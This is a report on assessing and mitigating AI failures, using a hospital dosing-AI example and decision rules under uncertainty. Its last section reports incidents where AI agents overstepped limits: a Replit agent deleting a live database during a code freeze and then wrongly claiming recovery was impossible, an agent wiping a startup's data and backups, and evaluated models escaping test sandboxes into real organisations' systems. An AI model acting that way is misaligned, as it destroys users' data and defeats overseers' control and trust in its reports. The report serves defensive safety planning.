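### Overloaded fallbacks and lost trust

Stopping the AI also has consequences. If a pharmacist needs 6 minutes to work out a dose by hand, 1,300 orders a day take 130 hours. If the hospital has only 100 pharmacist-hours a day, 300 orders go unfilled on the first day and 900 are waiting by the end of the third. Switching off the AI would prevent 6.5 wrong doses a day but delay 300 orders, some of them urgent.

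The same kind of queue held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco. This example also shows why a common-cause failure is worse than a local one. If only one hospital had switched off its AI, it could borrow pharmacists from its neighbours, but it couldn't if they had all switched off the same AI that morning.

Trust may take longer to restore than the software. Pharmacists who relied too heavily on the AI before the fault may override it afterwards even when it is right. Some patients may stop taking medicines that were correct all along. A team that ends its scenario when the supplier fixes the update will miss these harms.

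Even experienced planners underestimate knock-on effects. In 2026 the UK raised its rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis showed that it would affect essential services much more than officials had expected. The official Covid-19 inquiry found that planners before the pandemic had not adequately considered how one risk could set off others in a "domino effect" (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024).

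A team can reasonably stop tracing the effects of a failure when the next consequence would no longer change its plan. If another organisation, such as the ambulance service, would have to deal with that consequence, the team should tell that organisation before stopping.

### Deaths, money and rights

To compare failures, teams often put consequences on a severity scale. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of how the British government assesses national risks, reproduces the scale from the 2020 risk register. Two of its measures are:

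| Level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | Less than £10 million |
| B | 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million |
| C | 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| D | 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| E | More than 1,000 | More than £10 billion |

A scale like this is quick to use and doesn't require more precision than anyone has. But the top level has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as one that kills 200,000. Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that capped scales understate the most severe risks. This matters a great deal for outlier events, which often fall in the top level. The simplest remedy is to write the estimated numbers beside the level.

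The scale also implies a monetary value for each death. The top of level A puts 8 deaths beside £10 million, or £1.25 million per death, while the top of level D puts 1,000 deaths beside £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The government described these figures as indicative and not as strict criteria, so the implied values are probably a side effect of choosing round numbers, but an organisation that copies the scale will also adopt them.

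Some harms barely register on such scales. If the dosing AI gave one ethnic group too little pain relief, it might kill nobody and cost the hospital almost nothing, but it would still be discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms to rights are difficult to estimate even in words, and that economic, physical and rights-based harms may have no common measure. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI system unacceptable. A team can avoid some of the difficulty by listing each type of harm separately and deciding in advance which ones it would never accept.

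Reversibility should have its own entry, separate from severity. A hospital can refund a wrong charge, and doctors can often correct a wrong dose if they learn of it in time, but nobody can undo permanent kidney damage or recall leaked medical records. If two failures have the same severity score, the one that becomes permanent within hours needs much faster detection.

### The reasonable worst case in Britain

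The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. Under government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be challenging but plausible and based on appropriate background information. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without services such as electricity for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, up to half the population falls ill.

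These are not forecasts, and health officials who use the same approach state this explicitly in the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025). The register does give likelihoods, covering five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. It treats the changing effects of AI as a chronic risk, which officials assess separately from sudden emergencies, so a sudden AI failure would more likely appear under an entry such as digital resilience failure.

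For the hospital, a reasonable worst case might be the path in the event tree where pharmacists lose concentration and the alarm fails, which results in 218 wrong doses. To defend this choice, the team should be able to explain why the audit would find the fault by day 14.

The British government also keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. The hospital's equivalent is having enough staff who can calculate doses by hand. The Royal Academy of Engineering proposed going further by plotting each risk by its impact and by how well prepared the country is for it, with likelihood a secondary concern. It tried the idea on a flooding scenario with officials and other experts.

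Insurers use fixed scenarios to see how losses could accumulate. Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate groups of insurers do business, gives every group the same set of disaster scenarios, such as a hurricane hitting Miami, and asks how much it would have to pay in each. Because the scenarios are the same, Lloyd's can add up the losses and see whether too many of its members are exposed to the same disaster. A regulator could do something similar for AI by asking every hospital what it would do if a particular model became unusable for three days. The regulator might find that the hospitals all planned to hire the same temporary pharmacists.

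### Borrowing losses from similar risks

An organisation with no record of AI failures may be able to use records from a similar process that has better data. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting with the pattern of losses from that process. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, this might be the record of older robots that didn't use AI.

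One version of the method adds a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εG(t)

F(t) is the chance that a loss in the borrowed data is no larger than t. G(t) is the same chance for a distribution with much larger extremes, and ε is the chance that a loss comes from G. Experts choose ε and the shape of G by judgement. In the other version, the analyst starts with the borrowed distribution almost unchanged, updates it as data about the AI arrive, and replaces it if it fits badly.

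The hospital could use the first version to estimate detection time. Suppose its past software faults took 2 days to detect on average, and experts allow a 2% chance that a fault is hidden well enough to go undetected for 100 days. The average then rises to about 4 days. Half of the new average comes from the 2% of cases for which the hospital has no data, so most of the argument should be about those.

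Perrier tried the approach on an imaginary delivery business, comparing a version without AI to one that used AI at all three stages of its work. In one simulation, AI cut the chance of a large loss from 17% to 5% but raised the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes from about 50 to 63 units. A second simulation modelled the links between stages differently and used a higher cut-off for a large loss. There, AI raised the chance of a large loss from 4% to 11% and again made the worst outcomes more severe.

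These results are much weaker than they look, because Perrier assumed from the start that AI would bring rare, extreme failures. One of the assumptions also seems to be a mistake, since the "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.7 percentage points, while the ordinary errors in the same model average about 8. Anyone who borrows a distribution should check what its extremes mean in practice.

The analogy can fail in more basic ways. Mechanical robots tend to wear out one at a time, while a bad update can stop every AI robot in the company at once. Losses from older systems may also have stayed small because staff knew how to take over by hand. A borrowed distribution can fit hundreds of ordinary days and still be badly wrong about the worst one, so more data won't necessarily expose the problem.

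### When a detailed story seems too likely

Adding detail to a scenario can only make it less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a less detailed version of it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although a break occurs in every case where both events occur.

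Scenario planning could easily make this worse, since a good scenario is full of causal detail. As with premortems, one vivid story can also take up too much of the budget.

People who have to choose between scenarios will form an impression of how likely each one is, even if planners aren't using the story to estimate a probability. A good description of the update doesn't change the number of patients, which is still 91, but it can influence that impression. Planners can limit this effect by removing every detail that makes no difference to the response. If the hospital would do the same thing after a bad update or a corrupted database, the scenario can begin with wrong doses. The team can save the vivid version for training staff, who need something concrete to react to.

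### Who decides what is reasonable?

The choice of worst case can also be arbitrary. Hilton argued that Britain's worst case for pandemic influenza reflected what was reasonable to plan for as well as how bad a pandemic could be. Plans should follow from the worst case, because otherwise an organisation can make a threat look smaller by being unwilling to prepare for it.

Covid-19 exposed a more serious problem, because officials misjudged the consequences, which planners are supposed to know better than the odds. They had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks but expected influenza. In a 2023 House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), a speaker recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died.

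The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case and assess a wider range of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering had made a similar recommendation, and also questioned the assumption that a plan for the most severe scenario will cover milder ones. For example, a plan that starts when dozens of patients fall ill would do nothing about the hospital's small fault, which harms fewer than one person a day for 140 days.

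Using several scenarios shows how much depends on the arbitrary choice of scenario, though that choice remains. The hospital can vary one assumption at a time and record where its plan stops working. For instance, if staff can phone 150 patients in a day, the plan works for 91 wrong doses but not for 218. Because that limit comes from the hospital's own capacity, it remains useful even if people disagree about which scenario is reasonable.

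Planning for consequences can still distract people from preventing them. According to NHS Providers, the Inquiry found that Britain's pandemic planning had focused on handling the impact of the disease rather than stopping its spread. A hospital could make the same mistake by preparing to phone 218 patients without asking why one update reached every ward on the same night.

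## Choosing a strategy without reliable probabilities

Once a team knows roughly how much harm each failure would do, it has to decide how much to spend on protection. If it had reliable probabilities, it could choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Without them, it needs a different rule, and the available rules sometimes lead to different choices.

Suppose the hospital group is deciding what to do with its dosing AI for the next five years. It has estimated its total loss from each of three options in three situations. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

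| Option | No failure | Silent dosing error | Sudden outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the system as it is | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| B: add dose limits and a staffed fallback | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| C: withdraw the system | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The silent dosing error is the kind of fault that gave 91 patients the wrong dose. Option B costs $2 million whatever happens and cuts the harm from a dosing error from $40 million to $8 million, so the total loss if one occurs is $10 million. Option C costs $6 million for extra pharmacists, and AI failures no longer affect the hospital.

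The easy first step is to drop any option that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. If a supplier offered a second checking program with losses of 3, 38 and 14, the hospital could reject it without knowing any probabilities, because B is better in all three columns. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the team still has to choose among them.

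### The smallest worst loss and the smallest regret

The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 40 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so the hospital would choose C and withdraw the system. Economists call this rule maximin because they usually state it in terms of gains, as maximising the minimum gain.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. As Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later, criticised the rule's pessimism and suggested an alternative, now known as minimax regret. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss that any option would have given in the same situation:

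regret = loss from this option − smallest loss in the same column

If a dosing error occurs under A, the hospital loses 40 when it could have lost 6 by withdrawing the system, so its regret is 34. The full set is:

| Option | No failure | Silent dosing error | Sudden outage | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 34 | 11 | 34 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Minimising the greatest regret leads to B. Its loss is never more than $4 million above the best the hospital could have done.

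Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. It would still select C if withdrawing the system cost $9.9 million, even though B would cost only $2 million if nothing went wrong. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models of the climate and the economy, similarly finds that the rule is often too conservative.

A group of hospitals can also choose different options for different hospitals. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses a mixture, which limits the damage from either mistake, while under maximin the planner still gives everyone the same treatment. If the hospital group's losses are proportional to the number of hospitals, the best mixture is B in three-quarters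 of them and C in the other quarter, which reduces the greatest regret from 4 to 3. Some pharmacists in the quarter without the AI would also stay in practice at working out doses by hand.

### Break-even probabilities

Neither rule uses probabilities, but the table also shows how likely a failure would have to be to change the best choice. Leave outages aside for now, and let p be the chance of a dosing error over the five years. The expected losses are:

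- A: 40p
- B: 2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p
- C: 6

B has a lower expected loss than A when 2 + 8p < 40p, which means p is above 6.25%. It has a lower expected loss than C when 2 + 8p < 6, which means p is below 50%. The same answers come from a general formula for the break-even probability:

p* = cost of protecting needlessly / (cost of protecting needlessly + benefit of protecting when it was needed)

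Moving from A to B loses 2 if no dosing error occurs and gains 30 if one does, so the break-even probability, p*, is 2/(2 + 30), or 6.25%. Moving from B to C loses 4 if no error occurs and gains 4 if one does, so p* is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

B is therefore the best choice whether an expert puts the chance of a dosing error at 10% or 40%. The team only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below each threshold.

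For a truly rare failure, 6.25% may still sound high. Over five years, though, it is equivalent to about 1.3% a year. Outages also lower the threshold. If q is the chance of an outage, B beats A when

32p + 13q > 2

If the chance of an outage is 10%, B is worth buying when the chance of the dosing error is at least about 2.2%. If the chance of an outage is above about 15%, B is worth buying even if the dosing error never happens. Hospitals have records of outages, so they can sometimes justify B from those records alone and also gain protection against the dosing error, without having to estimate how likely that error is.

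*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. If the doctor knows only that the chance of illness lies within a range, and the threshold falls inside that range, the minimax-regret choice depends on whether the midpoint is above the threshold. Minimax regret therefore doesn't always favour more protection. In the hospital's choice between A and B, a range of 1% to 20% has a midpoint of 10.5%, which is above the threshold and favours B. A range of 0.1% to 10% has a midpoint of about 5%, which is below the threshold and favours A.

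### Info-gap analysis

All of this assumes that the estimated losses are accurate. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis to measure how wrong an estimate could be before an option stops being acceptable.

The hospital first needs a limit. Suppose it cannot accept a loss above $12 million. B costs 2 and leaves an estimated 8 of harm from a dosing error. If the true harm is larger than the estimate by a fraction h, B stays within the limit as long as

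2 + 8(1 + h) ≤ 12

which gives h ≤ 0.25. B can therefore tolerate dosing harm 25% above the estimate. A exceeds the limit even if the estimate is exactly right. C has no dosing harm at all, and its own cost could double before it reached 12.

A margin of 25% is small. When the hospital allowed for pharmacists trusting the faulty AI too much, its estimate rose 3.6-fold, from 91 patients to 328. A similar error in the table would raise B's loss to about $31 million. It would also change the minimax regret result to C, because B's greatest regret is above $6 million once its loss from a dosing error is above $12 million. The case for B therefore depends heavily on how well the limits and the fallback work.

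An organisation needs to set its limit before doing the calculation. In the outline of risk management that Ziosi and colleagues follow, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. A manager who saw the results first could raise the limit to $20 million, which would increase B's margin from 25% to 125% without any change in the hospital.

Info-gap analysis also starts from a best estimate, then considers progressively larger errors in it. That is reasonable when the estimate is roughly right, but an estimate for an outlier event could be wrong by a factor of ten, so knowing that a plan can cope with a 25% error would be of little use.

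### Robust decision making

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a way of using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty without trying to make better predictions. Analysts simulate each strategy in thousands of widely varying futures, look for what its failures have in common, improve it and test it again. The people affected by the decision take part throughout, so they can question the assumptions and suggest alternatives.

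The $8 million estimate for B assumes that the limits and the fallback prevent 80% of the harm and that the fault lasts as long as expected. The hospital can vary both assumptions. Each entry in this table is B's total loss in millions of dollars, and the loss limit is still $12 million.

| Share of harm prevented | Half as long as expected | As expected | 1.5 times | Twice | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
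| 50% | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 62 |
| 60% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 50 |
| 70% | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 38 |
| 80% | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

B is acceptable in only 9 of the 25 futures. Nearly all the failures on the right-hand side happen because the fault lasts too long, and better dose limits would help only if they prevented about 90% of the harm. The team might therefore add a device that automatically stops the AI after half the expected time, for an extra $0.5 million. The improved B is acceptable in 20 of the 25 futures. It fails only when the other protections prevent just 50% of the harm, so the team can next test how much harm those protections prevent.

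A count like "20 out of 25" is not a probability. If the hospital had added a column for faults that last ten times as long, the original B would have scored 9 out of 30, even though the real risk would be the same. Treating every future as equally important also amounts to giving them all the same probability, which nobody has justified. The pattern of failures is more useful than the score because it depends less on how many futures the analyst included.

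Simulations are also limited by the model behind them. If the model doesn't include the possibility that an empty warning list could be mistaken for a sign that an order is safe, even a million runs can miss that failure.

### Adaptive plans and triggers

The hospital doesn't have to make the whole decision today. An adaptive plan starts with one option and sets triggers for moving to another. For example:

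| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists catch fewer than 60% of the wrong doses planted in a test | Withdraw the AI until they improve |
| The supplier can no longer say which model the software uses | Withdraw the AI within a month |
| The limits pass every test for two years and outages become rare | Consider a cheaper fallback |

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to respond. If hiring pharmacists takes six months, withdrawing the AI after the first serious dosing error is a poor plan. It would also do little about a silent error, which the hospital might not notice for weeks. Triggers based on conditions that staff can check every month, such as how carefully pharmacists review orders, are usually better than triggers based on the failure itself.

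Adaptive plans work only if the alternatives stay available. If a hospital lays off the pharmacists who can calculate doses by hand, option C becomes much more expensive, even if it is still in the plan. The original table omits this reason to prefer B to A.

Managers may also ignore a trigger when it occurs, particularly if acting on it is expensive. Naming the person who must act and giving them the authority to do so makes this less likely.

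### An insurance policy that nobody buys

Minimax regret has an odd property. Suppose an insurer offers the hospital a policy that costs $12 million and pays a fixed $51 million after a dosing error, but nothing after an outage. Under option D, the hospital keeps the system as it is and buys the policy. Its losses, in millions of dollars, are then 12 with no failure, 12 + 40 − 51 = 1 with a dosing error, and 12 + 15 = 27 with an outage.

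The smallest possible loss from a dosing error is now 1 instead of 6, so the regrets in that column change.

| Option | No failure | Silent dosing error | Sudden outage | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 39 | 11 | 39 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Adding D changes the best choice from B to C, even though the hospital doesn't choose D, whose greatest regret is 23.

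The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff never showed that the rule leads to worse results. Manski argues that a decision-maker wants to do well in the choice they actually face, and that consistency across imaginary sets of options has no value in itself. With the policy available, the hospital could have cut its loss from a dosing error to $1 million, so it has more to regret if it chooses B.

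This is a fair reply as long as the policy is real. But a manager who wants to withdraw the AI could add the insurance policy to the list of options just to make B look worse. The team can guard against this by including only options it could adopt and by repeating the calculation, leaving out each rejected option in turn. Dropping dominated options first would not remove the insurance policy, because no other option dominates it. Dominated options can't change the result anyway, because they never have the smallest loss in a column by themselves.

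### Scenarios missing from the table

Leaving out a scenario can do more damage than adding an option. If nobody had thought of silent dosing errors, the hospital's table would have had only two columns, "no failure" and "sudden outage". B would then have dominated C, with losses of 2 and 4 against 6 and 6. The team would have rejected withdrawal immediately and chosen B even under maximin. Dominitz and Manski (2025) warn that an unrealistically short list of possibilities can make a reasonable option look dominated.

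Adding a scenario can also change the answer. Suppose a flu outbreak leaves the hospital short of pharmacists, and the losses are 3 for A, 5 for B and 20 for C. C's worst loss is now 20, so maximin leads to B instead of C. Someone who wants a particular result can often get it by choosing which scenarios to include.

Manski, who defends these rules, acknowledges that decision theory does not try to deal with possibilities that nobody has listed. He and his colleagues once used minimax regret to compare climate policies, assuming that one of six climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski later conceded that there was no good reason to think any of the six was.

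Dominitz and Manski propose a partial solution in their November 2026 paper. In the usual approach, a scenario is either on the list or off it. They would let planners weight each scenario from 0 to 1 by how fully it belongs on the list, then multiply its regrets by that weight. With the insurance policy on offer, a weight of 0.5 for dosing errors and 1 for everything else would lower B's greatest regret to 4.5 and leave C's at 6, so the hospital would return to B.

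These weights are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, so a team can add a scenario without reducing the weight of the others. Under this method, if a team has chosen the option that is best in one scenario, giving that scenario more weight will never make the team switch to an option that does worse in it. Maximin with weights can cause such a switch.

Dominitz and Manski also add a scenario for "none of the above". The losses in it are unknown, but planners may be able to bound how much they differ between options. Suppose the hospital drops the insurance policy and decides that, in an unforeseen failure, B could cost at most $20 million more than withdrawing the AI, the safest choice. If "none of the above" has weight w, B's weighted regret in that scenario is 20w. The hospital would switch from B to C once w rose above 0.3. This is a version of the precautionary principle,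 which favours a well-understood option over one that could bring unpleasant surprises.

A weight of 0.3 is hard to interpret. Two experts who disagree about the probability of an unknown failure will probably disagree about its weight too, and no later event can show which of them was right. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to choose a weight, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find the weights useful. The limit on harm is more practical, at least where an organisation can cap its losses.

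### When the failure is extremely unlikely

Minimax regret can also lead to far too much spending. If the chance of a dosing error over five years is one in 1,000, and outages are again left aside, A is much better value, with an expected loss of $40,000 compared with just over $2 million for B. If 1,000 similar hospitals all chose B, they would spend $2 billion in total, and on average one of them would avoid $32 million of harm.

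The regret table is the same whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in three, so a team that uses only the table commits probability neglect. Defenders of the rule reply that it is for cases where nobody can justify a figure like one in 1,000. Manski assumes that people will use whatever they know about probabilities, even if that is only a rough range. If every expert on the team can justify a figure well below 6.25%, and outages are rare too, the hospital should choose A.

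That is convincing, but it means the team can't avoid discussing likelihood altogether. It has to ask whether it has good reasons to think the failure's likelihood is below the threshold. Two years without a failure would not be enough.

Manski's other, more modest defence is that no rule for choosing among undominated options, including maximising expected benefit, deserves universal acceptance, so an adviser should explain which option each rule would select and leave the choice to the person responsible. That may frustrate a hospital board that wants an answer, but the board can be more confident in an option that several rules select. If the rules disagree, the board can see which assumption to investigate. For this hospital, the most useful next step would be to test how much harm the dose limits prevent.

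### Manski on minimax regret and superintelligence

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski explain maximin and minimax regret and use them to discuss whether AI will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data. They don't apply these rules to the larger decision the title might suggest, which is whether to build machines far more capable than people.

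Some argue that no decision rule is more intelligent than another. In their view, intelligence matters earlier, when someone decides which possibilities are realistic. Listing too few possibilities reflects false certainty, and listing too many ignores what people know. They admit that this only moves the problem to deciding what counts as "realistic", which nobody has defined precisely.

In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people in the same way would not narrow that range much. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do.

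Incident reports have the same weakness, because collecting more of them won't show how many wrong doses nobody noticed. A hospital would need a different kind of evidence, such as an audit of randomly chosen orders.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on current machine-learning methods will do better than people at this. They based this view on a review of published methods and didn't test any recent models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do. Their point about missing information is stronger, because even a very capable model can't recover unrecorded facts without other evidence or assumptions.

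Minimax regret would be difficult to apply to superintelligence itself. An analyst would have to estimate the loss if it caused a catastrophe and the loss of its benefits if people didn't build it. Both losses could be enormous, and the answer would depend mostly on which one the analyst estimated to be larger.

### Robust decision making in AI policy

By late 2026, researchers had only begun to use robust decision making for AI policy. The clearest application is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND. Sytsma built an economic model and tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The simulations varied how quickly automation spread and how much it raised productivity, among other things.

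Sytsma compared policies by their regret, how often they achieved the desired result, and their effects on growth and inequality. He separated automation that replaces human workers from automation that improves processes machines already carry out. All the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for the second kind, whatever the policy goal.

The study shows that the method can handle an AI question with many unknowns. But the study was about growth and inequality, not AI failures, and its results depend on the economic model. Analyzing a sudden failure that disabled the same system in thousands of companies would require a different model.

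Other work argues for this approach without applying it. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined several long-term scenarios for AI's effects on the US economy and concluded that policies that work across scenarios would be especially valuable. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), RAND's Robert Lempert argues more generally that when even experts are sure to be surprised, advice that relies on predictions can damage trust and lead to worse decisions.

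*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers the proposal closest to a risk team's work. It suggests that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency has done for other emergencies. Governments could not afford anywhere near everything on the list, so they should give priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones, and review their choices when agreed warning signs appear. Otherwise, they may react to whichever risk is in the news.

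No published study appears to have used robust decision making to choose safeguards against a particular AI failure and then checked whether the choice was good. Organisations that use AI could start on a much smaller scale than governments. The hospital's 25 futures fit in a spreadsheet, and its pharmacists could check the assumptions in an afternoon.

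## Designing systems so that failures do less harm

The hospital's case for dose limits and a staffed fallback depends on how well those safeguards work. Safeguards can limit what the AI can affect, stop a failure from spreading, let people undo it, keep the service running, or pay for the losses. In July 2025, a small company had an AI failure when several of these safeguards were missing.

### The database that a Replit agent deleted

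Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. According to SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

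The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Replit also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it never suspected. After the deletion, the agent reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it by hand.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. Replit's user guide *Development and production databases* describes how the company now separates the two kinds of database.

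| What was missing | What Replit changed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate live database | The agent can read live data but can't change it | Changes to the database's structure still reach the live copy when the user publishes the app |
| An enforceable freeze | Users can switch to a mode in which the agent only discusses plans | SaaStr doubts that this truly enforces a freeze |
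| Reliable advice on recovery | Users can restore data with one click, and the agent can consult Replit's documentation | The agent may still give wrong advice |

Users must approve structural changes to a database before they take effect, and Replit flags any that could remove data. But a user who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename will still lose the column's contents. Some older copied apps also shared a live database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

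The agent generated messages attributing the loss to panic over empty search results, but these messages are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the software. Separating the databases prevents the same loss whatever the cause.

### Reducing exposure

In a staged release, a small share of users get an update first. The hospital's faulty update gave 91 patients a wrong dose in 14 days. If the hospital had tried it on a tenth of its orders (130 a day), about 9 patients would have received a wrong dose in that time.

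The hospital might also find the fault in a trial before the full release. If 2% of doses are wrong and pharmacists catch 75% of those, they correct 1.5% of orders because of the fault. By the 3/n rule, they have a 95% chance of making at least one such correction in about 200 orders (3/0.015), which takes less than two days. If only 0.2% of doses are wrong, they need about 2,000 orders, or about 15 days. Even then, one correction wouldn't look unusual, so a trial of a week or two would probably miss the rarer fault.

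Staged release also misses failures that appear only at scale. For example, twenty robotaxis would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. The main drawbacks are that most users wait longer for improvements and staff have to support two versions at once.

Narrow permissions limit what the software can do, so they protect against any failure in which it goes beyond its job, including ones nobody has imagined. They don't help when it does its permitted job badly. A dosing AI has to be able to recommend doses, so it can always recommend wrong ones. Narrow permissions are also inconvenient, and staff who are tired of approving routine actions may grant broader access.

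Limits on quantity can help with permitted actions. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to $500 each. If the agent pays 1,000 false invoices, the company loses $500,000 without a single payment breaking the limit. A daily limit on the total works better. If the limit is C and staff take T days to notice the fault, the loss L is at most

L = C × T

If an agent has a limit of $5,000 a day and the company notices a failure within three days, the company can lose no more than $15,000. But if it runs 20 agents with separate limits, it could lose $300,000, so all the agents should share one limit.

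The hospital's maximum dose for each drug would block gross overdoses but, like the limit on single invoices, would let smaller errors through. The hospital could also pause the software when it recommends unusually high doses for more than, say, 20 patients in a day. Any such limit will sometimes stop legitimate work, most often on the busiest days.

### Stopping a failure from spreading

Separating systems keeps a failure in one from reaching others. The hospital could give its dosing AI a read-only copy of the drug database, so that no fault in the AI could corrupt the original. The AI could still get doses wrong, and its copy would sometimes be out of date.

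Separation can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner left the connection open. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The models had been told in the test instructions that there was no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

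The earliest incident was in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July 24. It had started looking because OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. All four took place in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so that partner's set-up was a weak point for several models.

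In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It asked its partners to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to monitor runs as they happen. For its own tests, it added software that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Checking for an open connection isn't enough by itself, because OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw in a test environment that had no open connection.

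These fixes had a price. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. By the end of August it blamed both, including the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents. Good separation would have prevented the harm under either explanation.

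### Making actions reversible

Backups and delays give people time to notice a mistake. They protect against almost any cause of lost or altered data, as long as the failure can't destroy the backups too.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live data and its backups when an AI coding agent sent one command to its hosting company, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had credentials with broad permissions.

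Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for people who used its website. Tom's Hardware reported that commands sent by other software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the delay to those commands. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the company had built its protections into the screens that people click through, while agents tend to use other routes. Any organisation that gives an agent access to older software should check for this gap, because the software's designers probably assumed that a person would read any warning.

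A delay or backup has to last longer than it takes to notice the failure. Someone who loses a live database will probably know within minutes, so 48 hours is plenty. If a fault slowly corrupts patient records and nobody notices for 14 days, a hospital that keeps seven days of backups will have only corrupted copies. Replit allows seven days to recover a whole database that a user has removed, which is reasonable for an obvious loss but wouldn't be for a subtle one.

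Backups take up storage space, and restoring from a nightly copy can still lose up to a day of new records. Someone also has to practise restoring them. SaaStr recommends checking recovery procedures without relying on the AI's knowledge, which is sensible given that its agent gave the wrong answer at a critical moment.

Restoring a backup can't undo harm to a patient, so when an action is irreversible, the delay has to come before it. If the hospital held the most unusual 5% of orders for a second pharmacist to check, it would hold 65 a day, and checking them would take 6.5 hours at 6 minutes each. Some patients can't wait, so doctors would need an emergency override, and someone would have to check how often they used it. Delays are equally important before software sends private data outside the organisation.

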